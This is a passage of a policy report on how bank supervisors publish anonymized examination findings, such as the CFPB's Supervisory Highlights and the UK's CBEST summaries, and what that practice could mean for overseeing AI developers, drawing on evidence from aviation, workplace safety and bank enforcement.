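# Publishing anonymized examination findings: a bank supervision practice and its use for AI safety

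## How bank supervisors publish findings without naming banks

In bank supervision, government agencies routinely check that banks and other financial companies are sound and obey the law. The US agencies include the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which each supervise part of the banking system, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 to oversee compliance with laws that protect borrowers and account holders. Their main tool is the examination, an inspection of a firm's records, systems and staff that takes place whether or not anything has gone wrong. A finding is a fault or weakness that examiners record and tell the firm to correct.

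Bank supervisors and the banks they examine must both keep examination findings confidential. Supervisors in several countries still publish some findings, with the bank's name and identifying details removed, so that other banks can check their own operations for the same faults. This practice is relevant to AI because a regulator that examined the companies training the most capable models would learn the same kind of information and would have to decide what to do with it.

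### One fault, from the loan file to the public page

A dealer who sells a car on credit often sells the loan contract to a finance company, along with a list of the car's optional features. Some American dealers listed features the cars did not have, such as undercoating. The false list made the car look more valuable, which helped the dealer find funding for the contract. It also inflated the loan, so the borrower paid interest on the missing features. The CFPB's account of what happened next (Federal Register, 2023) concerns the servicers, the companies that collect the payments.

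The CFPB (2026) outlines the steps of an examination in a guide for companies new to supervision. The agency chooses firms based on the risk they pose to consumers and notifies them. Examiners request documents and information, review them, interview staff and test individual transactions. They also assess the firm's compliance management, meaning the training, monitoring and internal checks it uses to comply with the law.

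In the car loans, the evidence was that servicers treated dealers and borrowers differently over the same false charge. After processing a loan, servicers contacted borrowers to check that the car had the options listed. Borrowers rarely noticed a discrepancy. When one did, the servicer paid the dealer less but did not reduce the borrower's debt, and kept charging interest on it. After a repossession, servicers compared the car with the list, got refunds from dealers for the missing options and put the money toward what the borrower still owed, but did not return the interest.

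Examiners usually tell the firm their preliminary conclusions during the examination. They consult the agency's lawyers, then send their findings in an examination report or a supervisory letter. In this case, they applied a three-part statutory test to the servicers' conduct. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The injury was the excess interest. Borrowers could not avoid it because most people cannot tell by looking which options a car has, and the examiners saw no offsetting benefit. They also judged the practice abusive, a separate legal category, because the servicers knew that some of their balances were inflated and took advantage of borrowers who could not know this.

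In a typical case, the CFPB next issues a matter requiring attention, the formal notice that a firm must correct a weakness. The CFPB uses these notices to set specific goals for the firm and then follows up on them. Most cases end there, and the agency refers only a minority of its supervisory work to its enforcement division. It treats a finding as part of a process for improving compliance rather than a final ruling that the firm broke the law. In the car case, the CFPB directed the servicers to stop.

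The CFPB published the fault on July 26, 2023, in the thirtieth issue of its series *Supervisory Highlights*. The issue covered examinations completed between July 2022 and March 2023, so other firms learned of the fault between four and thirteen months after the examiners had finished. The entry on phantom options explains the mechanism and the legal reasoning in enough detail for another servicer to ask its own staff what happens to the interest when a dealer refunds the servicer for a missing option. It does not give the servicers' names, the number of loans or the sum of money involved. It ends with the order to stop and does not state whether the borrowers got their interest back, whereas the next entry, on servicers that cancelled automatic payments without proper warning, records that they compensated customers.

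### Why the summary can be public when the report cannot

Everything in that story before July 26 was confidential supervisory information, which includes examination reports and related records. US law limits how banks and officials can disclose it. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the CFPB's definition covers documents that a government agency prepares while supervising a firm, communications between the agency and the firm about supervision, and any information derived from those documents. Under that definition, a summary of examination reports is also confidential, and the CFPB can publish one only because its rules make an exception.

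The exception is in section 1070.41 of title 12 of the federal regulations, under *Confidential Information* (2020) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of the rules. Paragraph (a) forbids the CFPB's current and former staff, its contractors and anyone else who holds confidential information from disclosing it, except where the law or the rules provide otherwise. Paragraph (c) allows the CFPB, "in its discretion", to disclose material that it derives from or creates using confidential information. The material must not identify, "either directly or indirectly", any particular person, including a company, to whom the information pertains.

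Under the rule, the CFPB must do more than leave out a firm's name, because a description so specific that competitors could guess the firm would identify it indirectly. The CFPB may identify a firm that consents, where asking is practicable. The rule allows the agency to publish but does not require it to, so a new director can stop publishing without changing the rule. Only the CFPB has this permission. A bank may show its examination report to its own directors and employees, its affiliates, its lawyers and its accountants, but the report remains the CFPB's property, and the bank would need the agency's written approval to share it with competitors as a warning.

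Like the CFPB's rule, the Federal Reserve's definition, also in the eCFR, covers information derived from supervisory records. Supervisors defend this secrecy mainly by arguing that banks and their examiners need it to talk frankly.

### *Supervisory Highlights*, 2012 to 2025

The CFPB released the first issue of its *Supervisory Highlights* (2012) on October 31, 2012, according to the law firm Orrick's notice to clients, *CFPB Reports Examination Findings, Updates Examination Manual, and Details Supervisory Appeals Process* (2012). The issue covered the agency's first fifteen months of examinations. In it, the CFPB said it would not name any institution and would point all institutions to the activities that deserved a careful look. It preferred to help firms avoid problems or correct them early.

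The entries were concrete from the beginning. When the CFPB announced the issue, it described card companies that had raised the credit limits of customers under 21 without the consent of the older co-applicant, typically because the company had no procedure for sending that person the request. The agency reported that its non-public work had brought remedies to 1.4 million consumers.

The same announcement named Capital One, Discover and American Express, which had been the targets of public enforcement actions for deceptive practices that yielded about $435 million in refunds. So the CFPB has never kept all of its examiners' findings anonymous. It withholds a firm's name while it handles the problem through supervision, but not once it takes the case to public enforcement.

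The CFPB took time to settle on a drafting convention. In 2012 it wrote of "one or more situations" in which "the financial institution" had fallen short. By the thirtieth issue it generally wrote of institutions in the plural and warned that a finding might concern one firm or several. The "servicers" of the car loans may therefore have been a single company. The plural makes it harder to work out who was at fault, but it also keeps readers from knowing whether examiners found a fault once or everywhere, which would matter to a compliance officer with limited time.

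Industry lawyers also objected early on that the CFPB was setting industry-wide standards through supervision when it should have been writing rules (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB releases first Supervisory Highlights report*, 2012). The objection has some merit, because a US agency that makes a rule must normally publish a draft and consider comments, while no one outside the examination can comment on a finding before it appears. The CFPB had itself promised "clear guidance about the standards of conduct expected" of firms. A published finding does not bind other companies, which must follow the statute and the regulations. But a prudent company will treat it as a forecast of what its own examiners will say, so it may see little difference between a finding and a rule.

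The agency then published one to four issues in most years. The index page for the series, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights*, lists general issues and special editions on mortgage servicing, credit reporting, the COVID-19 pandemic and "junk fees". Issue 38 of *Supervisory Highlights* (Winter 2025) was a special edition on advanced technologies that dealt partly with AI in lending.

### The series in 2026

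The CFPB stopped most of its examination work in February 2025, when Russell Vought took over as acting director. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) that the CFPB had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations because they did not fit its new priorities. In January 2026, officials told examiners to expect fewer than 70 examinations that year, all virtual, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026). The article compares this with an earlier average of more than 600 "supervisory events" a year, which exaggerates the fall because supervisory events include more than examinations. *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026) cited people with knowledge of the matter who said the agency had selected roughly 70 companies, about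 half the usual number.

The remaining examinations also produce fewer written findings, which leaves less material for public summaries. Under a "humility pledge" that examiners read aloud to each firm, the CFPB now reserves matters requiring attention for patterns of lawbreaking with substantive, identifiable harm to consumers, and for clear breaches of disclosure requirements. Gillison's sources said that more than half of the spring 2026 examinations went through an expedited review, which means that examiners recorded minor lapses at most. The administration says that supervision had become too onerous and that it wants examiners to concentrate on core risks. Austin Hinkle, a former senior lawyer in the supervision division, suggested instead that the leadership had picked the wrong companies or was telling staff to back off.

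On June 2, 2026 the CFPB removed 35 back issues of *Supervisory Highlights* from its website, although the numbering ran to 38. American Banker's *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* put the total deleted from the site since mid-May at roughly 3,800 items. The Internet Archive has copies of the reports, the employees' union keeps a clone of the old website, former staff have posted the reports on private sites, and the thirtieth issue is still in the Federal Register. But firms lost an official, searchable place to find them. Mark McArdle, a former CFPB official who now works for a mortgage company, told American Banker that firms had relied on the historical reports to show state regulators why they had taken certain compliance steps. The compliance software company Ncontracts' *July 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) advised readers to save whatever they needed from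 the archive and start building other sources.

On June 22, four Democratic senators wrote to Vought to ask why the agency had removed the reports, who had decided it, and whether publication would continue (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They set a deadline of July 2, but a committee source told FedScoop that month that he had not replied (*Vought ducks Dems’ questions about CFPB website deletions, source says*). Vought has since left the post. In September, the committee sent Brian Johnson's nomination for director to the full Senate on a party-line vote, as Williams (2026) reported in *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*. The next director will probably decide whether the series continues, since paragraph (c) leaves that to the agency's discretion.

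### Other ways to publish without names

The FDIC's annual *Consumer Compliance Supervisory Highlights* (2026) has a similar title to the CFPB's report but is more statistical. It covers about 2,755 state-chartered banks, with sections on overall performance, the violations examiners cited most often, and complaint trends. Cooley's *FDIC Issues 2026 Consumer Compliance Supervisory Highlights*, a law firm's digest, reports 1,155 violations from about 825 examinations in 2025, or roughly 1.4 per examination. A reader learns how common a violation is, which the CFPB's use of the plural conceals. But a tally of violations by statute is much less useful for understanding how a bank came to commit one, or how another bank might catch it.

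The Federal Reserve relies more heavily on counts. Its examiners issue notices called matters requiring attention and, for more serious weaknesses, matters requiring immediate attention. Its twice-yearly *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) gives aggregate figures for both. Drawing on the June edition, Roland (2026) reported in *IT risk is biggest category needing attention for US banks under $100bn* that information technology and operational risk, including cybersecurity, was the largest category of the more serious notices at banks with under $100 billion in assets. A bank's board might use that result to decide where to send its auditors, but could not use it to find a specific fault.

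Counts can also be hard to interpret. The same edition shows that the number of outstanding notices fell substantially for banks of all sizes. But supervisors had also closed or downgraded some notices to fit new principles under which examiners give less weight to procedural and documentation shortcomings. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* judged it unclear how much this change had contributed to the fall. Readers can't tell from the total alone whether banks improved or examiners became more lenient. A described case is less exposed to this problem because the reader can see what the examiner objected to.

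British and Singaporean supervisors also conduct thematic reviews, in which examiners look at one subject across several firms and usually publish a summary. Published examples include the Bank of England's reports on CBEST, its program of simulated cyberattacks on financial firms, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore's review of how banks manage AI risk. The Federal Reserve conducts similar "horizontal reviews", in which staff examine several large banks with the same scope to compare their practices, according to its internal watchdog (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026).

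The examiners ask every firm the same questions, so a thematic summary can describe the range of good and bad practice, and a firm can work out roughly where it stands. These summaries usually leave out which firm did what, and they often omit the full story of any single failure. Their samples tend to be small and deliberately chosen, so "most firms" in a thematic review may mean only a few firms.

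### Findings and incident reports

People discussing AI oversight often conflate examination findings with incident reports. When something goes wrong, or nearly does, someone, usually the firm itself, writes an incident report and sends it to an authority. California's SB 53, for example, requires AI developers to report certain serious events, which the law calls critical safety incidents, to the state.

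A finding comes from an inspection and does not require a triggering event. Congress gave CFPB supervision three purposes: to assess compliance with the law, to learn about a firm's activities and compliance systems, and to detect risks to consumers and markets. Examiners can pursue all three before anyone has been harmed.

The thirtieth issue of *Supervisory Highlights* describes both weak procedures and individual incidents at companies that compile credit reports. These companies may supply reports only to customers with a lawful purpose. Examiners found that the companies' procedures created an unreasonable risk of supplying the wrong people, partly because there was no adequate process for rechecking customers who showed signs of misusing reports. That weakness was a finding in itself, but the companies had also sometimes supplied reports despite having reasonable grounds to think that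 the customer had no lawful purpose. Each of those disclosures could have led to an incident report if someone at the company had noticed it and thought it worth reporting.

A firm cannot report violations it has not detected, and the CFPB warned in its first issue that a firm with a deficient compliance system may be unable to detect its own. The interest on nonexistent car options would have been unlikely to appear in an incident report for a different reason, because nothing had malfunctioned. The servicers' ordinary procedures produced the overcharge every month, and the borrowers seldom knew about it.

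Incident reports can alert supervisors to sudden failures they might otherwise miss, because examiners visit only occasionally and look at a limited set of subjects. Supervisors can also use an incident as a reason to examine. But an authority that receives incident reports and cannot examine firms will learn mainly about events that firms notice and recognize as reportable. Publishing those events without names might be useful, but the authority would still have little to publish about weak procedures that have not yet caused an incident, which are much of what bank examiners write about.

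## Whether anonymized findings change what firms do

Examiners tell a bank to correct the faults they find, whether or not the findings are published. Publishing is therefore useful mainly if other firms read the findings and act on them without being ordered to. The evidence that they do is mostly indirect, and some of it seems at first to suggest that they don't.

### Four ways a nameless finding could work

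In the simplest case, a firm learns of a fault it did not know it had. A loan servicer that read the CFPB's entry on missing car options in July 2023 could have searched its own accounts for the same overcharge that week. If this happens often, examiners should find the fault less often at firms they have never visited, and the decline should start after publication. The natural measure is the recurrence rate, the share of later examinations that find a fault described in an earlier publication. This kind of learning matters most for obscure faults, because most heads of security already know, for example, not to keep passwords in a spreadsheet.

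A firm may also know about a fault already and correct it only because the publication suggests what examiners will look for next. British regulators have encouraged firms to read their summaries this way. In the Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021), a letter about the results of simulated cyberattacks, they told firms that regulators might use the themes "to structure future supervisory interaction". Lawyers make similar inferences. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, they warned that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets, would pursue AI failings it had detected at more than 200 companies.

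If firms act on published findings mainly because they expect to be examined, they should make more corrections shortly before scheduled examinations. They should also correct published faults more often than similar unpublished ones, and make fewer corrections once they stop expecting an examination. The CFPB's retreat since February 2025 has roughly created that last condition in the United States, but the agency examines so few firms that it is badly placed to observe the result.

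Firms may also change because they compare themselves with their peers. A board may learn from the findings that competitors manage something its own bank does not, but only if the supervisor describes good practice as well as bad. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) does this, with examples drawn partly from supervisory work. If comparison drives change, the weakest firms should improve the most and the gap between firms should narrow. A supervisor would have to score the same firms over several years to see this. Comparison might also discourage change, since a bank that reads that its faults are common may decide it is doing no worse than anyone else.

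Finally, a firm may ignore a published finding that later becomes a formal standard. This route is the easiest to trace, because anyone can check whether a fault in an examination summary reappears in a draft rule. But firms would then change their behavior around the date of the standard, and publication might have contributed little, since the regulator could have written the same standard from its confidential files.

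### Three years of simulated attacks on British finance

The UK's CBEST program makes it possible to follow similar faults over several years. The Bank of England runs it with the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that oversees the soundness of individual firms. The program covers banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructures (such as payment systems) whose failure could harm the wider financial system.

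In each test, threat intelligence specialists first work out which attackers might plausibly target the firm and what they would want. The usual candidates are state hackers, organized criminals and malicious insiders. Accredited testers hired by the firm then imitate those attackers on its live systems, and the regulators learn how far the testers got and whether the firm's staff noticed. The firm agrees a repair plan with its supervisors. After each cycle, the regulators combine the results into an anonymized summary.

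At first the regulators sent these summaries to the senior manager responsible for cybersecurity at each firm. The 2021 letter drew on more than 400 findings from tests of 20 firms, and the Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023) drew on more than 350 from 14 firms. For that second cycle, the regulators published the covering letter but withheld the appendix containing the findings, according to the Bank of England's *Letter from the Bank, PRA, and FCA ‘2022 CBEST thematic findings’*. They first published a report in full with the 2023 cycle, according to the FCA.

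Three full reports, for 2023, 2024 and 2025, are now available to compare. The last came out in January 2026 (A&O Shearman, *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report*, 2026). The table groups the weaknesses the regulators listed in each report.

| Weakness | 2023 report | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | Not stated | Not stated | 13 |
| Excessive access rights | Poorly secured privileged accounts; accounts with more rights than they need | Few restrictions on administrator accounts; shared privileged accounts | Few restrictions on administrator and service accounts |
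| No second proof of identity at login | Critical assets such as servers | Administrator logins and critical systems | Not among the listed weaknesses, though the regulators suggest the remedy |
| Weak or exposed passwords | Credentials in easily accessible internal repositories | Passwords in plain text; credentials on internal file shares | Passwords in plain text; credentials in spreadsheets and open file shares |
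| Poor configuration | Insecure templates and certificates | Inconsistent settings; unpatched systems | Inconsistent settings; unpatched systems |
| Too few barriers inside the network | Insufficiently separated corporate networks | "Flat" networks; no barrier between development and live systems | No barriers between critical assets, or between development and live systems |
| Gaps in detection | Too little logging; too few specialist staff | Poorly tuned monitoring; undetected removal of data | Poorly tuned monitoring; undetected removal of data |
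| Staff and public information that help attackers | Technical details in job descriptions and on social media | Phishing; sensitive details in job descriptions | Phishing; sensitive details in job descriptions; helpdesks that barely check who is calling |
| Weak protection of stored data | Inadequate protection of stored and transmitted data; inconsistent backups | Not listed | Weak encryption of stored data |

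Six of the eight weaknesses appear in all three reports, several of them in nearly the same words. Some are hard to correct. Dividing up a large bank's network can take years, and the regulators were already calling network weaknesses "a recurring issue in CBEST testing" in 2023. But in each of the three years, testers also found firms giving away details useful to attackers in job descriptions, which are easy to fix by editing the advertisement.

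American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* presents the 2025 results as a sign that Britain's most important financial institutions still struggle with basic precautions, despite repeated, realistic testing. The article also attributes several passages from the 2024 report to the 2025 one, an understandable mistake because the two reports' lists are so similar.

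Firms did appear to improve in one area, threat intelligence, which means gathering and using information about likely attackers. Firms rate themselves on this as part of each test. In 2023 and 2024, they gave themselves low scores for planning the work and for carrying it out. By 2025, most firms rated carrying it out as their strongest area, and average scores exceeded the firms' targets in every area, although planning still scored lowest. Regulators had twice pointed out the weakness, so the improvement could be a response to their findings. But this is the only part of the reports that relies on firms' own ratings, so it may partly reflect a change in how firms score themselves.

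In the 2025 report, the regulators wrote that faults come back because quick repairs often leave the underlying problem in place. For example, a firm can patch the server that the testers broke into and still have no reliable list of its servers. If the regulators are right, firms' not knowing about the published faults is a small part of the problem, and describing those faults again will help mostly where it persuades a board to pay for the larger repair.

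### What the repeated weaknesses can and cannot show

Neither the table nor the reports can show that publication has failed, mainly because the regulators do not reveal how many firms had each weakness.

A fault could appear in the report nearly every year even after most firms had fixed it. Suppose that 80 percent of eligible firms once kept passwords in open file shares, and that publication helped cut this to 20 percent. If the regulators then tested 13 firms at random, the chance of finding at least one with the fault would still be about 94 percent (one minus 0.8 to the thirteenth power). Readers couldn't tell from the text whether firms had improved this much or not changed at all. The regulators say that they select the most significant findings, but they don't explain how common a fault has to be to qualify.

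The tested firms also change from one cycle to the next. Because the reports are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether a fault found at a bank in 2025 is new to that bank's tests or one that the bank had promised to repair years before. A repeated fault means that the bank's own repair plan failed, which has little to do with publication. A fault at a firm that had only read about it is much better evidence on whether publication works.

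The attacks also change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed to the 2025 report, warned that AI has made phishing easier and malicious messages harder to recognize. Staff who would have passed a test in 2023 might fail a harder one in 2025. Testers are also looking for a way in, and one exposed password may be enough. A firm that has removed nine out of ten exposed passwords is safer against a careless intruder, but a patient one may still get in, and the firm may contribute the same finding to the annual summary as it did before.

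The regulators' published counts are also hard to interpret. Findings per firm rose from about 20 in the 2021 cycle to about 25 in the next, which could mean worse security, more thorough testers or a different set of firms. For 2025 the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test, but a tactic is a step in an attack and a finding is a weakness, so this figure cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

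The number of real cyber incidents depends on how often attackers try as well as on how well firms defend themselves, so it may not measure success better than simulated attacks do. In October 2026, incidents reported to the FCA reached their second-highest monthly level in five years (Seers, 2026, *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years*), but firms could have improved while the number of attempts grew faster.

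The main difficulty is that there is no comparison group of similar British firms that went without the reports, because the regulators want every firm to read them. The three lists show that describing a basic fault is not enough to get rid of it across an industry, but they don't show whether the reports led to a large improvement, a small one or none.

### Repeat violations in *Supervisory Highlights*

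The CFPB's series has the same problem. In the Fall 2022 issue, ten years after the first, the agency said its examiners kept finding the same violations, so critics could fairly question what anonymous publication had achieved.

However, the agency chooses whom to examine partly by the risk to consumers, which pushes the number of repeat findings upward. Examiners also have good reason to look for a fault in lines of business where they know it is common. If publication led careful firms to correct a fault, and examiners then concentrated on the careless firms that ignored it, the share of examinations in which they found the fault could rise even as it became rarer across the industry.

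Because the CFPB writes in the plural, "servicers" in two successive issues could be one company that examiners caught twice. That would reflect badly on the agency's follow-up, but it wouldn't show whether other firms changed their conduct after reading the findings. The FDIC's counts are easier to compare over time, but a bank can break the same statute in different ways from year to year.

Former CFPB official Mark McArdle recalled firms citing past issues of the series to state regulators, which is some direct evidence that firms used it. Someone at each firm must have read the issue and connected it with a decision. But this is one person's account, and a firm may cite an issue to support something it had already decided to do.

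Figures from the past two years will be even less informative, because the CFPB's cutbacks would lead it to record fewer repeat violations even if companies' conduct had stayed the same or worsened. Anyone who finds a decline after February 2025 should first suspect that reduced examinations caused it, before crediting the publications.

A better test of publication's effect would take faults that examiners found in the same year and compare how often the published and unpublished ones later turned up at firms examiners had not visited before. Analysts would have to allow for the agency's choice of what to publish, since it probably favors faults it believes are widespread. The CBEST reports contain no such comparison, and outsiders cannot make one from *Supervisory Highlights* because they never see the unpublished findings.

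### From a finding to a standard

The influence of findings on later standards is easier to trace, at least in published documents. In the 2024 CBEST report, the British regulators said they would start consulting in the second half of 2025 on how firms should manage technology and cyber risks. On November 19, 2026, they published draft guidance on cyber resilience for banks, insurers and other financial firms. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the guidance is meant to clarify how existing rules apply to cybersecurity and adds no new ones.

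This may be the consultation the regulators had promised, arriving late. It covers the same subject and comes from the same three authorities, but that does not show how much of the draft is based on CBEST findings. The regulators had deliberately kept the findings reports separate from guidance, stating in both the 2024 and 2025 reports that these set no new regulatory expectations. A firm that took those statements literally could have waited for the guidance before doing anything.

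The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has moved more visibly from examining banks to setting standards. In mid-2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models, and that December it published its observations without attributing practices to particular banks. It described banks that kept an inventory of where they used AI and graded each use by how much harm a failure could do, so that the riskiest models got the most scrutiny.

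In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions generally. Under the draft, MAS would expect firms to identify their uses of AI, keep an inventory and assess how material each use is. Within a year, practices that MAS had observed at a few banks became proposed expectations for insurers and fund managers as well. MAS took comments until the end of January 2026 and proposed a twelve-month transition after issuing the final text. On that timetable, the guidelines could not take full effect before 2027.

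An insurer that read the 2024 paper closely would have had about a year's notice of the draft. That notice benefits the insurer and may make the eventual standard easier to introduce. But if insurers start keeping inventories in 2026 or 2027, it will be hard to know whether they were following the banks' example or preparing for the guidelines.

### Anonymous reports in aviation

Aviation has longer experience publishing safety problems anonymously, though it relies on reports from the people involved rather than on examinations. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the terrain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

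The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of hazards and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the authorities to urgent hazards, and publish accounts in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported the event within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

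These numbers show that people will report a great deal when they trust the recipient and get something in return, but they cannot show that the reporting made flying safer. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about a hazard may mean that the hazard grew or that more people chose to report it. American airlines did become much safer over the same decades, but they also acquired better aircraft, better training and cockpit warnings of approaching terrain.

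In a 2016 study in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley examined learning more directly. They used records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline had fewer accidents after it or other airlines had accidents and near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Their statistical model compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of danger.

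The study did not test the effect of reading NASA's summaries, and an airline hears about a competitor's crash through many channels. Still, it offers some support for the premise of publishing findings, that companies can learn from each other's problems. But many examination findings concern a weak procedure that has not yet hurt anyone, and these are more like the near misses that the study found airlines overlooked than the ones that alarmed them.

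### How AI companies respond to outside evaluations

For AI developers, the closest evidence comes from evaluations, in which outside researchers test a model for dangerous abilities or failures. An evaluation is narrower than an examination because it usually covers the model and not the company's internal controls. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three coauthors looked for public signs that companies had acted on evaluation results.

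One study collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

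The definition of a response was strict. The company had to document a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The 154 would include findings that a company corrected quietly, as well as those it addressed with a new safeguard that it announced without crediting the researchers, which its lawyers might well prefer. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. The 86 percent therefore measures how often outsiders could not confirm a response, and the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower.

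Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that anonymous publication would change what AI developers do by itself. These findings concerned identifiable models or developers, so customers, journalists and legislators could have asked the company what it had done about them. A company that reads about a fault at an unnamed competitor faces no such questions. Studies of banks and other firms that regulators name publicly offer some evidence of how much this pressure adds.

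The study's measure would also work badly for anonymized findings. A developer that publicly said one of these findings had led it to fix a problem would invite suspicion that it was the company at fault. If firms stayed silent for that reason, a publication could score zero even if it had prompted every developer to check its systems.

The evidence that governments acted on the findings was only slightly clearer than the evidence for companies. Casper and his coauthors documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case. They compared evaluation organizations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Bank examiners already have most of these mechanisms.

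## What naming firms or sharing privately achieves instead

The Belfer Center study of AI evaluations suggests that naming a company does not guarantee a public response. Naming has done more in other industries, and the American nuclear industry improved while keeping its inspectors' findings private. A regulator that publishes findings without names gives up some of the benefits of naming firms and of sharing findings privately.

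How much naming a firm adds to an anonymized finding depends largely on why other firms respond. They may check their own operations for the same fault, which an anonymized finding can also prompt. Or they may improve their operations generally, whatever the fault was, because they do not want to be named publicly next.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, standardized its publicity rules. Its regional offices were to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in three. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not tell the public about the cutoff.

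An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but is more likely to appear in the local paper. The economist Matthew Johnson used this difference as something close to an experiment. In a draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), he compared what OSHA later found at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers of each employer.

The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Workplaces near an employer just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than those near an employer just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the estimated effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73 percent drop from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36. Over the three years after a penalty crossed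 the cutoff, nearby workplaces in the same sector also had 47 percent fewer inspections triggered by deaths or multiple hospitalizations. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, and the effect on violations disappeared when Johnson substituted arbitrary cutoffs for the real one.

The most quoted figure from this research, the number of inspections equivalent to one press release, is less solid than the 73 percent. The 2017 draft estimated at least 40, but the published version, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), estimated 210.

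Johnson also tested whether employers were learning about particular faults from the press releases. Violations that a release had not mentioned fell at least as much as those it described, which is evidence against this. In areas with above-median union presence, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection, but elsewhere it had no detectable effect. Johnson concluded that employers were trying to avoid costly demands from their workers. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, a former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

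Johnson's study shows that exposure can work without teaching anybody much, which is bad news for anyone hoping to get the same effect without names. It does not show that teaching fails, because most employers already know that a platform needs a guardrail, and a short press release written to embarrass someone is a poor way to teach. The result might be different for an obscure fault, such as charging interest on car options that did not exist.

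AI developers also may not respond as these workplaces did. Thousands of employers learned from a neighbor's bad press that OSHA had begun to publicize violations, whereas the handful of AI companies would all know about a naming policy on the day it began. Exposure also works only if it harms the company. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) warns that declining unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect even in workplace safety. It is a reasonable guess that engineers who can easily move to a rival, and large business customers, might apply the pressure at an AI company that unions applied in those workplaces.

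### Bank enforcement orders before and after 1989

When a bank's problems are serious enough, American regulators can issue a formal enforcement order, which is a much stronger step than a matter requiring attention. These orders name the bank, and regulators kept them secret until a 1989 law required them to make the orders public. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares orders from before and after the change.

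Once the orders were public, regulators issued more of them, stepped in sooner and relied more on signs of trouble visible to outsiders. They acted sooner and more often in counties with higher newspaper circulation, which suggests that publicity contributed to the change. This is perhaps the best argument for naming firms, because a supervisor who knows that the public will see its orders has a reason to act promptly. Anonymous findings create much less of this pressure, because no one can match a warning to the bank that later got into trouble.

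But the orders also became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate. Another bank reading one to find out what had gone wrong would have spent more effort and learned less. A publication meant to teach needs plain detail, so this drawback matters here even if it matters little to depositors.

Banks under public orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks under the earlier, confidential ones, and they failed nearly nine months sooner, as depositors withdrew their money. This happened even though they improved their capital ratios by 1 percent relative to banks without orders. These figures come from a 2020 draft of the study, reported in Chicago Booth's research digest *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*. The severe banking crisis in the years after 1989 may account for some of the difference. In a related project, *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit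 Volatility*, Kleymenova and Tomy found that most of the departing deposits went to neighboring banks and that deposits came back after the order ended.

The research covered only the regulators and the named banks, so it doesn't show whether other banks learned from the orders. Depositors clearly reacted because the banks were publicly identified, since they can't run on a bank they can't identify.

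### Letters that competitors can read

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reviews companies' filings and writes to them about passages it finds unclear or inadequate. It later publishes the letters with the companies' replies. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, examined the section of these filings in which a company describes the risks to its business. They used software that scores how similar two texts are, which distinguishes a rewritten section from one carried over from the year before.

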